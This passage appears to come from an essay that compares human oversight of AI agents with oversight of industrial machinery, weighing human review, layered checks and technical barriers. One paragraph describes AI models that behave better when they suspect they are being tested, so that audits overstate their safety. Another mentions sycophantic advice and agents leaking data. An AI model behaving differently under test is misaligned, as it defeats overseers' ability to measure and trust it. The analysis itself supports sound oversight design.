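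Omissions are harder to catch than errors, because an overseer can look up a wrong pressure limit but has nothing to look up when the AI leaves out a hazard. Siddique points out that nobody can confirm a machine's hazard analysis is complete before the machine enters service, and that five experienced engineers would write five different analyses of the same machine. A second AI might find the missing hazard, unless both were trained on similar material and have the same gap.

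### Where industrial machines are a poor guide

Comparing AI with industrial machinery may understate the problem because a language model, unlike a worn valve, can present its errors in expert style, with citations. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models tend to agree with what users already believe. An operator who suspects a blocked filter might therefore get a persuasive case for that diagnosis even if it is wrong. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

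Unlike a valve, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a recent model often considered whether it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in use. About 600 error-free outputs would then no longer show an error rate below 1 in 200, because that rule assumes the audited outputs are typical of the rest. Planted faults would still measure how well the overseer checks, but not how often the AI fails.

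An AI error can also affect more plants than a mechanical fault such as a worn valve. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that many organisations may buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. Operators in different plants could then receive the same bad advice in the same week, too soon to learn from each other.

In other respects the comparison makes oversight look harder than it is. A faulty code change can be undone, unlike a collision between a dozer and an excavator. Companies can log every step an agent takes, run automatic tests on its work and have it practise on a copy of the real system. A person can then spend an hour reviewing a problem instead of reacting within seconds. The tests also catch the faults they cover just as reliably after ten thousand clean results, because they don't depend on anyone staying attentive.

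A second AI can check far more work than people could read, but how much this helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it misses 10% of errors in general but half of the first AI's errors, five times as many errors will get through as a firm relying on the 10% figure would expect.

The practical distinction is whether people can reverse an action, and some digital actions are irreversible. Nobody can take back confidential data once an agent has sent it to a stranger, and a command from an office computer can open a real valve. The evidence from control rooms and mines applies to these actions with little adjustment.

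### Three positions on the role of people

Some people would keep human oversight as the main safeguard. Gaube and colleagues observe that many fields increasingly treat it as a critical and perhaps final protection. The best argument for it is that people notice dangers nobody planned for, as the workers in Western Australia did when they reported the drill rig with the wrong boundary. Keeping people in charge also makes it easier to say who is responsible.

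This position is expensive to apply properly. In the example with ten agents, one overseer has 12 seconds per request. Allowing two minutes would take ten overseers, which removes much of the reason for using agents. The overseers would also need planted faults, regular practice and protection from blame when they stop work unnecessarily. A company that won't pay for these measures is relying on the kind of oversight Green criticises. Adding staff also doesn't help if the overseers can't judge the work.

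Gaube and colleagues favour treating people as one layer among several. Some people would correct individual outputs as they appear, developers would look for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff would enforce legal and contractual duties. Article 14 fits this approach better than its critics sometimes suggest, because it focuses oversight particularly on risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. Reviewing patterns also avoids some of the attention problem, because a fault that occurs once in 20,000 requests is rare for one overseer but may appear every day in a large company's records.

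Layers provide less protection if the people in each one count on the others. If three layers each miss 10% of faults, independently of one another, 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If the people in each layer relax because the others exist, and miss 30%, 27 in 1,000 get past. The monitoring experiments suggest that people do relax in this way, but that they stop when they expect feedback on their individual performance. A company that uses layers should therefore measure each one separately.

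The remaining position is to rely mainly on technical barriers, such as automatic stops on a dozer or limits on which files and accounts an agent can use. These barriers work at machine speed and protect people even when the overseer isn't paying attention or doesn't know what the AI is doing. Lorries with automatic braking have lower crash rates, which is consistent with this view, and the Machinery Regulation similarly requires autonomous machines to perform their own safety functions.

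Barriers need a limit that engineers can define in advance. A spending cap stops an agent from making one large payment but not a hundred small bad ones, and no sensor can detect that a hazard analysis has left something out. People who favour barriers can reply that human overseers often miss such faults too. This argument is fair for rare faults in routine work but weaker for unusual situations, where an experienced person may be the only one who realises that the limit is in the wrong place.

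The industrial evidence best supports combining barriers with other safeguards. Barriers should be the main safeguard where harm happens quickly and can be measured. People can contribute more where they have time to investigate and can check something in the work. The case for relying on people as the main safeguard is weakest where one person supervises many AI agents doing work that person could not do.

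Any of these arrangements can fail before the AI starts work. Wilpinjong's managers had considered collision avoidance in their risk assessment and decided that it was not reasonably practicable. A better display or more training for the supervisor would not have reversed that decision. An industrial version of Green's proposal could have reversed it by requiring the mine to show an independent reviewer, before any dozer moved, that its supervisor could prevent collisions without a collision avoidance system.
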